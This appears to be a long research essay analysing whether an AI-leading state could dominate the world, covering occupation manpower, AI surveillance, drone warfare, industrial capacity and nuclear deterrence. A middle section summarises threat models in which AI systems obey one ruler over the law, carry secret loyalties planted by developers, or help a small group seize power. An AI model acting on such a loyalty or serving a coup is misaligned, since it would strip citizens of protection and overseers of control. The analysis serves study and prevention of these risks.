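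Most of the force can be local. In Malaya, police made up about 64% of the British total, and most of them were local. In Iraq, StrategyPage's *Peacekeeping* (2003) counted 6 foreign troops per 1,000 people in October 2003. The dissolved Iraqi forces would have added about 15 per 1,000, for a total of 21, if they had reported for duty and obeyed. James Dobbins of RAND, interviewed in *Occupation*, put the ideal force at 500,000 and a realistic one at 250,000 to 350,000. The United States had about 150,000 troops there.

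Quinlivan called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive". Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (2016) notes that he had just 13. The US Army and Marine Corps nevertheless adopted his approach in their 2006 manual, which said that many people considered 20 per 1,000 the minimum.

Later studies disagree about how much larger forces help. *The Myth of Force Ratios as core to COIN* (2012) reports that the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research centre, found a 54% chance of success with 20 troops per 1,000 residents and 83% with 40. But a Harvard study found that going from 5 to 80 per 1,000 raised the chance by less than 15 percentage points. StrategyPage reports that African peacekeeping missions have often succeeded with 5 or fewer. Woodford (2016), in *Manpower and Counterinsurgency*, finds that recent research generally links more troops to better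 results but does not settle the question. Governments also send more troops to harder places, which would hide some of the benefit. The ratio gives a fair idea of the scale of the task but is a poor predictor of success.

### Police who never refuse

With AI, the manpower needed to rule a country might no longer depend on its population. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and 175,000 informers in 1989, together roughly 16 per 1,000 people, but they could not read most of what they collected. A language model can read every message and transcribe every call, which would replace most of the informers and clerks. Drones and armed robots would replace patrols and, if necessary, firing squads.

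Replacing people would also remove their power to refuse. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig past armed police and soldiers who did not shoot, and the East German government fell within weeks. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that anyone seizing power has always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could do those people's work.

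Their paper describes three dangers. A head of state could deploy military and government AI systems that obey one person instead of the law. A developer could build a secret loyalty into a model, and it would spread to every army and ministry that used the model. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup, hack their opponents and design weapons. To prevent these, Davidson and his colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, outside experts to test for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to share access to the strongest systems.

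The paper is mainly about coups at home, which are one way a democracy could become a techno-authoritarian state, but its argument also applies to occupation. Suppose one machine on duty day and night does the work of three people. China would then need 46 million machines to match 138 million occupiers. If one person could supervise 50 machines, China would need fewer than a million loyal staff to run them, less than half the size of its present army.

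Factories around the world installed about 540,000 industrial robots in 2024. At that rate, building the 46 million machines would take 85 years, or between six and seven if output doubled every year. Small drones are much quicker to build, but they cannot search a house or run a prison. The leader would therefore probably need another way to rule in the first few years, when resistance would be strongest.

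### What Xinjiang shows about manpower

China has built the world's most intensive surveillance system in Xinjiang, a western region of about 25 million people, nearly half of them Uyghurs. From 2017 the authorities held perhaps a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps. A police database called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform combined records from cameras, checkpoints, phones and home visits. Human Rights Watch took apart the police's phone app in 2019 and found instructions for officers to investigate people for behavior such as using too much electricity or avoiding the front door. Leaked documents show that in one week of June 2017 the platform listed 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious, and that officials sent 15,683 of them to the camps.

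This system used a vast number of people, because surveillance produced more names to check and only people could do the checking, arresting and guarding. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted about 100,000 advertised security jobs in the year from August 2016, or 4 for every 1,000 inhabitants. The region built some 7,500 small police stations. The government also sent about 1.1 million officials, or 44 for every 1,000 inhabitants, to stay in people's homes for days at a time and ask about religion and politics. Security spending almost doubled in 2017.

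This is weaker evidence about the future than it looks, for two reasons. First, staffing may have peaked while the state was crushing resistance. When an Associated Press reporter returned in 2021, much of the razor wire and many of the checkpoints were gone, though people were still afraid. Second, the software of 2017 mostly matched faces, number plates and database entries. Unlike today's models, it could not follow a conversation.

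In other ways Xinjiang was an easy case. China had governed it for almost seventy years, about two fifths of its people were Han Chinese, and the state already ran its schools, banks and phone networks. An occupier of Brazil or Nigeria would start with none of that.

### Hiding and sabotage

People can avoid surveillance for years if they give up modern communications. Osama bin Laden lived for about five years in a house near Pakistan's main military academy, without a phone or internet connection, and sent messages by courier. American intelligence eventually found him by tracking a courier. An AI watching everyone could notice a house with no phone, but millions of poor households would look much the same. Hiding this way also limits what a resistance can do, and bin Laden could barely run his organisation from the house.

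Machines need power, spare parts and communications, and in a distant country these pass through places that local people can reach. Insurgents could stop a robot patrol without fighting it by cutting the power line to its charging station every night. Cyberattacks may also become easier for them. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about a powerful Anthropic model, predicts that similar hacking abilities will spread to competitors and then to open models, so that small groups could disrupt important systems. An occupier could slow this spread by confiscating chips, but that would cripple the economy it had conquered.

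American voters turned against the Iraq war largely because Americans were dying there. An occupier that used robots instead of soldiers would face much less anger at home over its losses, so it could tolerate sabotage for far longer.

### Ruling through others

Most empires relied on local people to help police their subjects. Around 1900, Britain ruled nearly 300 million people in India with about 1,000 senior civil servants and an army of some 220,000, two thirds of them Indian. That is less than one soldier per 1,000 inhabitants, not counting local police and the armies of Indian princes. At the same ratio, the world outside China would need about 5 million soldiers. If two thirds were again recruited locally, fewer than 2 million would have to come from China.

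A ruler who works through local governments has to watch them, since they have aims of their own. The Afghan government that the United States supported for almost twenty years collapsed before the last American troops had left. AI surveillance may be most useful for watching such governments. Monitoring a few hundred thousand ministers, generals and engineers is far easier than monitoring billions of people, and officials who know their calls are monitored will find it hard to plan a revolt.

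The dominant state might not even need clients if it only wanted to stop others from rearming. Iraq came close to this arrangement between 1991 and 2003. United Nations inspectors searched its factories, sanctions limited its imports, and American and British aircraft patrolled more than half of its airspace, while Saddam went on governing. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991 and had no active programme to build more, so the arrangement had worked better than Washington realised. But Saddam had obstructed the inspectors, American leaders did not believe the weapons were gone, and they chose to invade. A state that relied on AI to inspect the whole world could have the same trouble confirming that other countries had no hidden datacentres.

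### Could such a regime last?

80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, uses the term "stable totalitarianism" for a regime that demands complete obedience and lasts for centuries or longer. No regime has come close, as the Nazis ruled for 12 years and the Soviet Communists for 74. Foreign enemies, resistance at home, or a change of leaders and values ended or transformed each such regime. A world state would have no foreign enemies, and surveillance could suppress resistance. To prevent a change of leaders and values, a dictator could leave an AI in charge with instructions to pursue the same goals, and digital error correction could keep those goals from drifting.

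80,000 Hours puts the chance of this at below 1% over roughly the next century. Even if the technology allowed it and a dictator tried, the charity gives the attempt a 5% chance of succeeding, partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist. The economist Bryan Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. The two estimates are roughly compatible, since 0.5% per century adds up to about 5% over a thousand years. Both are guesses, and neither covers a world dictatorship that lasts fifty years and then falls.

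The plan for succession is obviously weak because, as a reader of *AI-enabled coups* points out, anyone who seizes power with AI has to trust it, with few people left who could keep it in check. Saddam could dismiss a general he suspected, but a ruler whose army, police and intelligence service all ran on one model would have to rely on that model's own answers to judge whether it was loyal.

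## Drones in Ukraine and Iran: whether AI favours numbers or quality

American forces won quickly in Iraq with tanks, aircraft and missiles that few other countries could afford. In the war Russia began against Ukraine in 2022, both armies now rely heavily on small drones that cost a few hundred dollars each. When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, they had far more advanced weapons than Iran and used AI to help choose thousands of targets. The wars in Ukraine and Iran are the best evidence so far on whether AI favours a few excellent weapons or many cheap ones, though much stronger AI could change the answer.

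### Millions of cheap drones

Ukraine built hardly any military drones when the war started. The lowest recent estimate of its output in 2026 is 5 million, from a NATO deputy commander (Novelly, 2026, *Ukraine will build 5M drones in 2026. NATO must learn how*). President Volodymyr Zelensky puts output at 10 million a year and wants to double it (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Travis Metz, who runs the Pentagon's main drone-buying programme, expects Ukraine to build 6 to 7 million first-person-view attack drones alone, or roughly 500,000 a month (Reuters, 2026, *Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine’s wartime output*). A pilot steers a first-person-view drone into its target while watching video from its camera.

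Russia publishes less, but its forces use even more drones than Ukraine's, according to Unmanned Airspace's *RUSI*, which quotes the British defence institute of that name. Citing Russian documents obtained by Ukrainian intelligence, Zelensky says Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones and similar weapons in 2027 (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*).

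Drones caused less than 10% of casualties in 2022 and up to 80% in 2025, according to a French institute cited in The Star's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026). Ukraine's defence ministry counts 302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by drones between January and 25 October 2026, or about 1,000 a day. ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) adds that officials checked every strike on video. Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 drones a day, or about nine per Russian casualty, which would cost $4,500 at $500 each. The true cost is uncertain because the casualty count comes from one of the warring sides and many drones scout or attack vehicles instead of soldiers.

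Drones in Ukraine have done more to stop armies from moving than to help them advance. Along a front of 1,200 kilometres, tanks, supply trucks and even stretcher parties risk attack whenever they leave cover. McCabe (2026) estimates in *Russian Blood and Treasure* that Russia had suffered about 1.4 million casualties by mid-2026, including 450,000 deaths, for marginal territorial gains, even though it has several times Ukraine's population and about ten times its economic output. A conqueror has to advance, so a weapon that makes advancing this deadly favours the defenders. But Ukraine has also had foreign money, intelligence and parts. If one state fought the whole world, its opponents would have no outsiders to supply them.

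### Jamming and guidance

Most of these drones depend on a radio link to a pilot. *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* (Scharre, 2024) points out that a drone that loses this link is useless, so both sides jam the signal. One remedy is to trail a fibre-optic cable behind the drone. Another is to add a small computer that recognises the target and completes the attack after the link fails.

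*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that a Ukrainian company sells such a guidance module for $300. It also cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, each arrival costs about $3,300 using $500 drones without the module and about $1,100 using $800 drones with it. The module raises the price of a drone by a factor of 1.6 and its chance of arriving by a factor of 5. Even under the square law, the more expensive drone would need to be only 2.6 times as good to be worth buying. A $300 improvement in quality has therefore made large numbers of drones much more effective, although many of the drones that arrive still hit imprecisely.

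Full autonomy is harder to achieve. Steckler reports that the best object-recognition models perform about 30% worse on a drone's small computer than in a laboratory, and that reasoning models run too slowly on board for combat. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, and LSE IDEAS (2026) cites an estimate that up to 80% of a mission's success depends on the pilot. The supply of skilled pilots therefore still limits how many drones a military can use.

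Expensive precision weapons lost much of their advantage as Russia adapted. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* gives Ukrainian figures for GMLRS, an American satellite-guided rocket. Nearly 70% hit their targets in 2022, around 30% in 2023 and 2024, and often only about 8% in 2025, largely because of jamming and better air defences. A nearly ninefold drop in effectiveness would cancel almost all of the 9-to-1 advantage that RAND's researchers regard as a likely ceiling.

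New drones can lose their advantage faster still. In the spring of 2026 Ukraine used thousands of interceptor drones, which chase and destroy other drones, to defend its cities against Russia's long-range attacks. Russia launched 2,500 long-range drones in one week of May, but its attacks then declined. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Russia then launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July, and that Ukraine began to shoot down a smaller share of what Russia sent. Ukraine needed months to perfect and mass-produce a defence against the new drones. A state whose AI could design and build a new type every month might keep its opponents' defences permanently out of date.

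### What better technology achieved in Iran

Steckler reports that American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in Iran in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. They used the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines data from many sensors and helps officers select targets. An official at an American intelligence agency said that image recognition had raised the number of targets staff could process each day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that adding Claude, Anthropic's language model, raised it to 5,000. That is nearly 15 times the number the Americans struck each day, which suggests that aircraft, munitions, human approval and the supply of worthwhile targets had come to limit strikes more than analysis did.

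Steckler judges that the speed brought little strategic success, much as huge numbers of bombing sorties did not win the Vietnam War. It would not make an occupation much easier either. Iran has about 90 million people, so an occupier would need 1.8 million soldiers and police by Quinlivan's ratio of 20 per 1,000 residents.

Faster targeting can also spread mistakes. An airstrike on a school in Minab killed more than 175 children and teachers, according to Steckler. Press reports citing American officials, summarised by Newsweek in November 2026, attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

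Defending against cheap weapons was expensive. Outside estimates put the price of a Shahed, Iran's main long-range attack drone, at $20,000 to $50,000, while an advanced Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, as much as 80 to 200 drones. The gap is smaller for ballistic missiles, which cost far more than drones, and an interceptor that saves a power station may be worth its price. The shortage of interceptors is harder to fix than their cost. The manufacturer delivered roughly 600 advanced Patriot interceptors in 2025. A defender using one per drone would have exhausted that supply in less than two days at the rate Russia launched drones in that week of May.

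Ukraine's interceptor drones, which cost a few thousand dollars, are a much cheaper defence. The Pentagon turned down a Ukrainian offer of help with Iranian drones, then asked for help once the United States was at war. It also copied Iran's Shahed drone. A company with perhaps fifteen employees won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 to build the copy, called LUCAS, and American forces were using it in combat within a year. The richest military in the world needed ideas from both its opponent and a much poorer partner, but it adopted them quickly, so weaker countries can't count on cheap weapons remaining their advantage.

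### Precise mass

For decades a military had to choose between many inaccurate weapons and a few accurate ones. Cheap sensors, chips and software now give one-way drones the accuracy that once required a cruise missile, so a fairly poor state can have both accuracy and numbers. Michael Horowitz, whose research explains why some military innovations are hard to copy, calls this combination "precise mass".

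RAND's researchers expect AI to shift the advantage further towards numbers. According to ScienceBlog, an aircraft without a pilot needs no ejection seat, life support or cockpit. Its owner doesn't have to keep pilots in practice and can store it for years like a missile. These savings are one reason the 950 drones in RAND's example could beat 300 better fighters at a lower total cost.

Cheap, accurate drones help a coalition if its members can make or buy enough of them, because even small countries can then inflict serious losses. But they help a single leading state if it can make far more of them than everyone else. RAND's three other findings can also help either side.

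### Hiding from AI

RAND researchers think AI could make war more confusing, even though it could also help armies combine satellite images, radar and intercepted messages into a single picture. They imagine "fog of war machines", AI systems that run deception continuously. Such a system would move decoys, generate false radio traffic, send real units out when no satellite was overhead, and occasionally reveal something true to make the lies more convincing.

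RAND's argument is partly mathematical. Matching observations from many sensors to many moving targets is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. An article in War on the Rocks identified the same difficulty in 2019. Approximate methods often find a good answer, however, and a commander needs that more than a perfect one, so this point is weaker than it sounds. RAND's stronger point is that even a superintelligence cannot analyse information it does not have.

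Decoys show how hard this could be. Suppose a defender has 100 missile launchers and 900 decoys, and the attacker's AI identifies each object correctly 90% of the time. It marks 90 launchers and 90 decoys for attack, so half of the attacker's missiles hit decoys. If the AI improves to 99%, it marks 99 launchers and only 9 decoys. But the defender can cancel this tenfold reduction in errors by building ten times as many decoys. The better AI would then mark 90 of the 9,000 decoys, and nearly half the missiles would again be wasted. The defence stops working if missiles become so cheap that the attacker can afford to hit everything, which precise mass might allow.

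Armies already use simpler forms of deception. Russian and Ukrainian forces use inflatable weapons, fake bunkers and cloaks that hide body heat. American marines once got past an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes or pretending to be trees. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes Chinese troops learning to change how their vehicles look to sensors, poison an enemy's data and flood its computers with noise. Deception can also make an enemy's AI strike civilians. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) discusses who would be legally responsible for such strikes.

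Better hiding mostly helps a coalition. Its members can survive by keeping some forces hidden across many countries, whereas the conqueror has to find nearly all of them and eventually move its own forces into the open. The conqueror could still disguise its preparations, and its AI would presumably be the best at doing so.

### Command and cyberdefence

RAND's researchers expect AI to leave in place mission command, in which senior officers set objectives and local units decide how to achieve them. They do not expect a brilliant AI general to bring total central control, or swarms of intelligent drones to end central control. Front-line units and headquarters each know things the other does not, and smarter machines at both levels cannot remove that difference, especially when jamming interrupts communications.

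This would make a coalition's divided command somewhat less of a handicap, since even a unified army would have to delegate. Delegating is difficult for a techno-authoritarian ruler who fears a coup. Such rulers tend to make decisions themselves, as Saddam did, but mission command requires them to trust people or machines far from the capital. A coalition would still have to agree on its objectives, which the six kingdoms facing Qin rarely managed.

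Cyberattackers now have an advantage because one flaw in millions of lines of code may be enough to let them in. RAND's researchers think AI could eventually reverse this by writing software with far fewer flaws. A coalition could then protect its networks even against a state with better AI, because there would be fewer flaws to exploit. But old software will remain in power grids, factories and weapons for years, and during that time a state whose AI finds flaws first could do great damage. AI security systems also create a new danger, since an attacker who takes control of one could gain access to everything it protects.

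Heitzenrater and colleagues call their assessment preliminary, and it is more about advising the American military than about world conquest. Their four findings mostly favour states that want to avoid defeat. But their calculation about numbers assumes that the side with better technology has fewer weapons.

### Factories, chips and shipyards

That assumption may fail if machines do most of the manufacturing. Numbers would then depend on factories, chips and software instead of recruits, and a state that led in automated production could have both the best weapons and the most. Under the square law, a state with a fifth of the world's resources needs weapons of 16 times the quality to match everyone else combined. If automation doubles its output of weapons while everyone else's stays the same, it needs 4 times the quality, and if automation quadruples its output, it needs no advantage in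 quality.

No country leads in everything such a state would need. The United States has most of the world's AI computing power, but China accounts for nearly 30% of world manufacturing, compared with about 17% for the United States. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024 and 34,000 in the United States. By the square-law calculation used for Victorian Britain, China's forces would need about 6 times the quality of the rest of the world's to match them, and American forces would need about 24 times.

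China's lead is especially large in drones. Steckler puts its share of the world commercial drone market at over 80%, and its share of the American market at 90%. The Pentagon's $1.1 billion drone programme will have ordered just under 200,000 small drones by February 2027. Ukraine makes that many in about 12 days. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* that about 60,000 of the planned purchases come from the programme's second competition. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wants another $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*.

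The same money will buy fewer drones in America than in Ukraine. Ukrainian factory workers earn roughly $500 to $700 a month, about a tenth of American pay. American rules also increasingly exclude Chinese parts, and one manufacturer told Steckler that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive". That is probably an extreme case, but Metz agrees that the first 200,000 drones are the hardest to build. Once the factories exist, output could rise much faster.

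The difference is greater still in shipbuilding. An American naval intelligence estimate that became public in 2023 put the capacity of Chinese shipyards at about 23 million gross tons a year and of American ones at less than 100,000, a ratio of 232 to 1. Most of that capacity builds merchant ships, and the United States still has larger and more experienced carrier and submarine forces. But merchant yards can also repair warships and build transports and simple drone vessels, so China could replace its losses at sea more easily than the United States in a long war.

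These dependencies could decide how much precise mass helps the weak. Both Russia and Ukraine buy Chinese parts, and Ukraine still needs them after years of trying to do without. If China were trying to dominate the world, it could stop selling motors, batteries and magnets to its opponents while its own factories kept working. The coalition would have to replace those supplies before it could use its larger population. If the United States were trying instead, it would have better chips and software but would need foreign parts for its drones. Its control over advanced chips is also less useful because small drones mostly use simple ones, and Russia obtains even Nvidia's small AI processors through intermediaries.

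### Why armies adopt AI slowly

A state can have excellent AI and good factories but an army that uses neither well. Steckler, a former army aviation officer, lists eight barriers to adoption in the American military: technical problems, resistance to change, bureaucracy, politics, weak industry, testing, fitting new systems into existing units, and the need for human approval.

The army's attempt to pair Apache helicopters with Shadow drones shows how several of these combine. It began in 2014 with an old drone that took too long to launch and could not fly in weather that an Apache could handle. Some units left their drones at home when they went to war. But officers won promotion by persisting and reporting success, so the programme lasted until 2025 and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Steckler's own squadron won an award partly for its commitment to the programme.

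A later programme, Replicator, promised thousands of autonomous systems within two years, but by its deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds of drones, mostly a model costing about $100,000 each. Commanders can also resist new software. In 2024, during fighting with the Houthi movement in Yemen, an American warship captain postponed an AI update, unsure how it would behave in combat.

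War removes bureaucratic obstacles to fielding drones much faster than practical ones. Ukraine cut its approval process for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks, partly because a cheap drone that fails is easy to abandon. Steckler expects a total war to remove most political and bureaucratic obstacles in the United States as well. It would not quickly create battery factories, trained operators or reliable autonomy. Steckler still wants to keep serious testing and human authority over lethal force, because soldiers will not use systems they distrust.

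Writers in journals linked to China's army report similar trouble. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 of their articles and found complaints about scarce data, inadequate algorithms and commanders who understand too little about AI. The journals may not reflect what units actually do, but they give little reason to think that an authoritarian army adopts AI effortlessly. A dictator can ignore protesting engineers and hostile legislators, but officers who are afraid to report failure could keep a bad programme going even longer than the Americans did.

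Many of the security experts interviewed for *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), considered the adoption of AI the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former navy secretary, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

Slow adoption can erase or reverse a lead. Suppose one state develops a system eight months before its rival but needs 30 months to bring it into service, while the rival needs 18. The rival will have it in use four months earlier. If both take equally long, the leader keeps its eight-month lead. An army mostly of machines might avoid much of this delay, because one software update could retrain every drone overnight, but the state would first have to build the machines and trust the update.

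An aggressor can also choose when to attack, so it can spend years building factories, training operators and revising its tactics while its future victims carry on as in peacetime. Ukraine had time to adapt because Russia failed to take Kyiv in the first weeks. A coalition that started preparing only after the first attack might not have that time.

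## Nuclear retaliation against a state with a large AI lead

A country that already has nuclear weapons needs much less time to prepare for an attack. If it could still retaliate after a surprise strike on its nuclear forces, it has a second-strike capability, and any attacker must expect to lose cities. Nuclear powers protect this ability by making their weapons hard to find or destroy. The United States divides its weapons among underground silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China also move missiles around on trucks, while Britain relies entirely on submarines.

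Conventional superiority offers little protection against nuclear retaliation. Lanchester's laws describe how one force destroys another, but a country can fire nuclear missiles at its enemy's cities even after losing every battle. A conqueror with a quality advantage of 10,000 would be no safer from those missiles than one with an advantage of 2, unless the same technology let it destroy or intercept them. James Fearon makes this argument in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He follows the strategist Thomas Schelling, who thought nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a country devastate another's population without first defeating its army.

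Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weak country defending its existence may outbid a strong one that merely wants more power. His main example is North Korea, whose economy is tiny but whose rulers have little reason to fear an invasion. The example is imperfect because North Korea also survived for half a century before its first nuclear test, with Chinese protection and with artillery in range of Seoul.

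### The arsenals in January 2026

The estimates in the table are from Kristensen and Korda (2026), *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. Warheads count as deployed if they are on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

| Country | Deployed | Stored | Usable total | Retired | All warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
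| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 586 | 620 | – | 620 |
| France | 280 | 10 | 290 | 80 | 370 |
| Britain | 120 | 105 | 225 | – | 225 |
| India | 12 | 178 | 190 | – | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 | – | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 | – | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 | – | 60 |
| World | 4,012 | 5,733 | 9,745 | 2,442 | 12,187 |

Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, but SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) notes that even 1,000 Chinese warheads in 2030 would be only about a quarter of what Russia or the United States has now.

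A state trying to dominate the world would have to consider the combined arsenals of all the other nuclear powers. The other eight have about 6,000 usable warheads if the aggressor is the United States, and about 9,100 if it is China. Not all would survive a first strike. Warheads in storage need preparation before anyone can fire them, and bombers on the ground are easy targets. Russia had about 67 strategic bombers at the start of 2025 and about 60 after Ukrainian drones attacked their bases.

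### Why 99% may not be enough

If a country has 200 warheads that its enemy cannot destroy on the ground in the first minutes of an attack, the enemy may still stop them later by finding the submarines or trucks that carry them or by shooting the warheads down. If each warhead independently has a probability *p* of being stopped, the expected number to arrive is 200(1 − *p*), and the chance that none arrives is *p*²⁰⁰.

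| Chance of stopping each warhead | Expected to arrive | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | less than one in a billion |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.95% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 98% |

An attacker could stop 99% of its opponent's warheads by combining two weaker capabilities. If its first strike destroys 90% of the warheads and its missile defence stops 90% of the rest, only 1% get through, though the attacker would still probably lose one or two cities.

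These figures assume that each warhead's fate is independent of the others, which is not quite true. Warheads on the same submarine survive or sink together, and each British submarine carries 40 (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, 2025). If the 200 warheads were on five such submarines, and the attacker had a 99% chance of sinking each one in time, it would have a 95% chance of stopping them all. The expected number of warheads to arrive would still be two, but if any arrived, at least 40 would.

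A single error can also make the whole attack fail. If there is a 10% chance that the attacker's AI has misunderstood something basic, such as which submarines are decoys, the overall chance of complete success cannot exceed 90%. Having several nuclear rivals lowers the odds further. An aggressor with a 95% chance of completely disarming each of eight countries has only a 66% chance of disarming all eight. It could try to take them one at a time, but the remaining seven would see the first attack and disperse their weapons.

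### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told 80,000 Hours in March 2026 that AI will probably not end nuclear deterrence. They regard submarines as the hardest target. The oceans cover tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could help an attacker find them by combining faint signals that mean little separately. But the defender can add noise, deploy decoys and guard the waters its submarines use. The attacker also has to find every submarine at almost the same moment.

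Trucks that carry missiles look more vulnerable, because AI is already good at finding a known type of vehicle in a mass of images. The defender also has cheap countermeasures here, including nets over roads, dummy vehicles and moving under cloud. Winter-Levy points out that many such measures do not require technology as advanced as the attacker's. Better recognition helps the attacker only until the defender builds more things to recognise, as with the launchers and decoys in RAND's fog of war.

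Attackers have some historical grounds for optimism. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the American navy could often track Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt. Winter-Levy accepts that such periods of vulnerability could recur, but notes that the United States never came close to finding every Soviet weapon.

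States can also use AI to hide their nuclear weapons. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, suggests that underwater drones could imitate the sound of missile submarines and that AI could insert false images into an enemy's satellite feed. According to the article, any lead in finding or hiding weapons is likely to be short-lived and hard to judge at the time.

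### Missile defence

Better defences would let an attacker tolerate some failures in its first strike, but current defences work only against small attacks. A missile travelling between the United States and Russia or China takes about 30 minutes. In that time, a defence has to detect it, predict its path and hit it in space, possibly while dealing with hundreds of other missiles and many more decoys. Winter-Levy cites a possible cost of around $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but certainly not Russia's. SIPRI puts the cost of Golden Dome, the American government's planned missile defence, at $1.2 trillion. The two estimates may cover different systems, but neither amount would pay for protection against a major power.

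In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation makes the strongest case that AI could change this. Pimpale argues that disarming a rival has always been too expensive rather than physically impossible. If a new missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the side with the missiles wins the arms race. If AI cuts the price of the interceptor to $100,000 and the rival has no such AI, the advantage reverses. The leading state could then afford thousands of satellites to search for weapons and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, even without progress in robotics.

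Pimpale's own figures make a tenfold saving look difficult. At two rocket companies whose accounts he examined, research and development made up 28 to 48% of spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22%. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, the cost of building and launching the rockets would also have to fall by 68 to 80%. Pimpale expects some of this fall, since parts are expensive partly because of their design and testing. But much of the rest of the cost is materials and physical labour.

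Space-based missile defence is expensive partly because most interceptors are over the wrong part of the world at any moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay on AI and deterrence, estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit to be sure of destroying one modern North Korean missile. At $100,000 each, those interceptors would cost $160 million, 160 times the price of Pimpale's $1 million missile. A real intercontinental missile costs far more. At $100 million, the ratio would be only 1.6 to 1, and a first strike that had already destroyed most of the missiles could shift the ratio in the leader's favour. The reversal Pimpale fears is possible, but it depends on prices that nobody can forecast well.

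Even perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, partly because it is concerned about American missile defences. Fearon and Winter-Levy both expect states to develop more such weapons if missiles can no longer get through defences.

### Interfering with command systems

The leading state might try to prevent retaliation by blocking the order to launch. Lalwani counts more than 150 systems in American nuclear command, and the Modern War Institute counts more than 250, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken a deterrent, but the hardest to assess, because outsiders know little about the systems' flaws or defences.

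Any disruption of communications would probably be temporary. A disruption lasting some hours could give an attacker more time to hunt for submarines, but it would not remove the weapons. Some countries have also planned for losing contact with their leaders. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister telling them what to do if Britain has been destroyed, and Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to enable retaliation after the leadership is dead.

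In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) add that old technology offers some protection. Nuclear bombs need no computer and are not on a network that a hacker could enter. The systems that carry launch orders are more exposed, so Fearon proposes disconnecting them more thoroughly from outside networks and using codes printed on paper.

### What each forecast depends on

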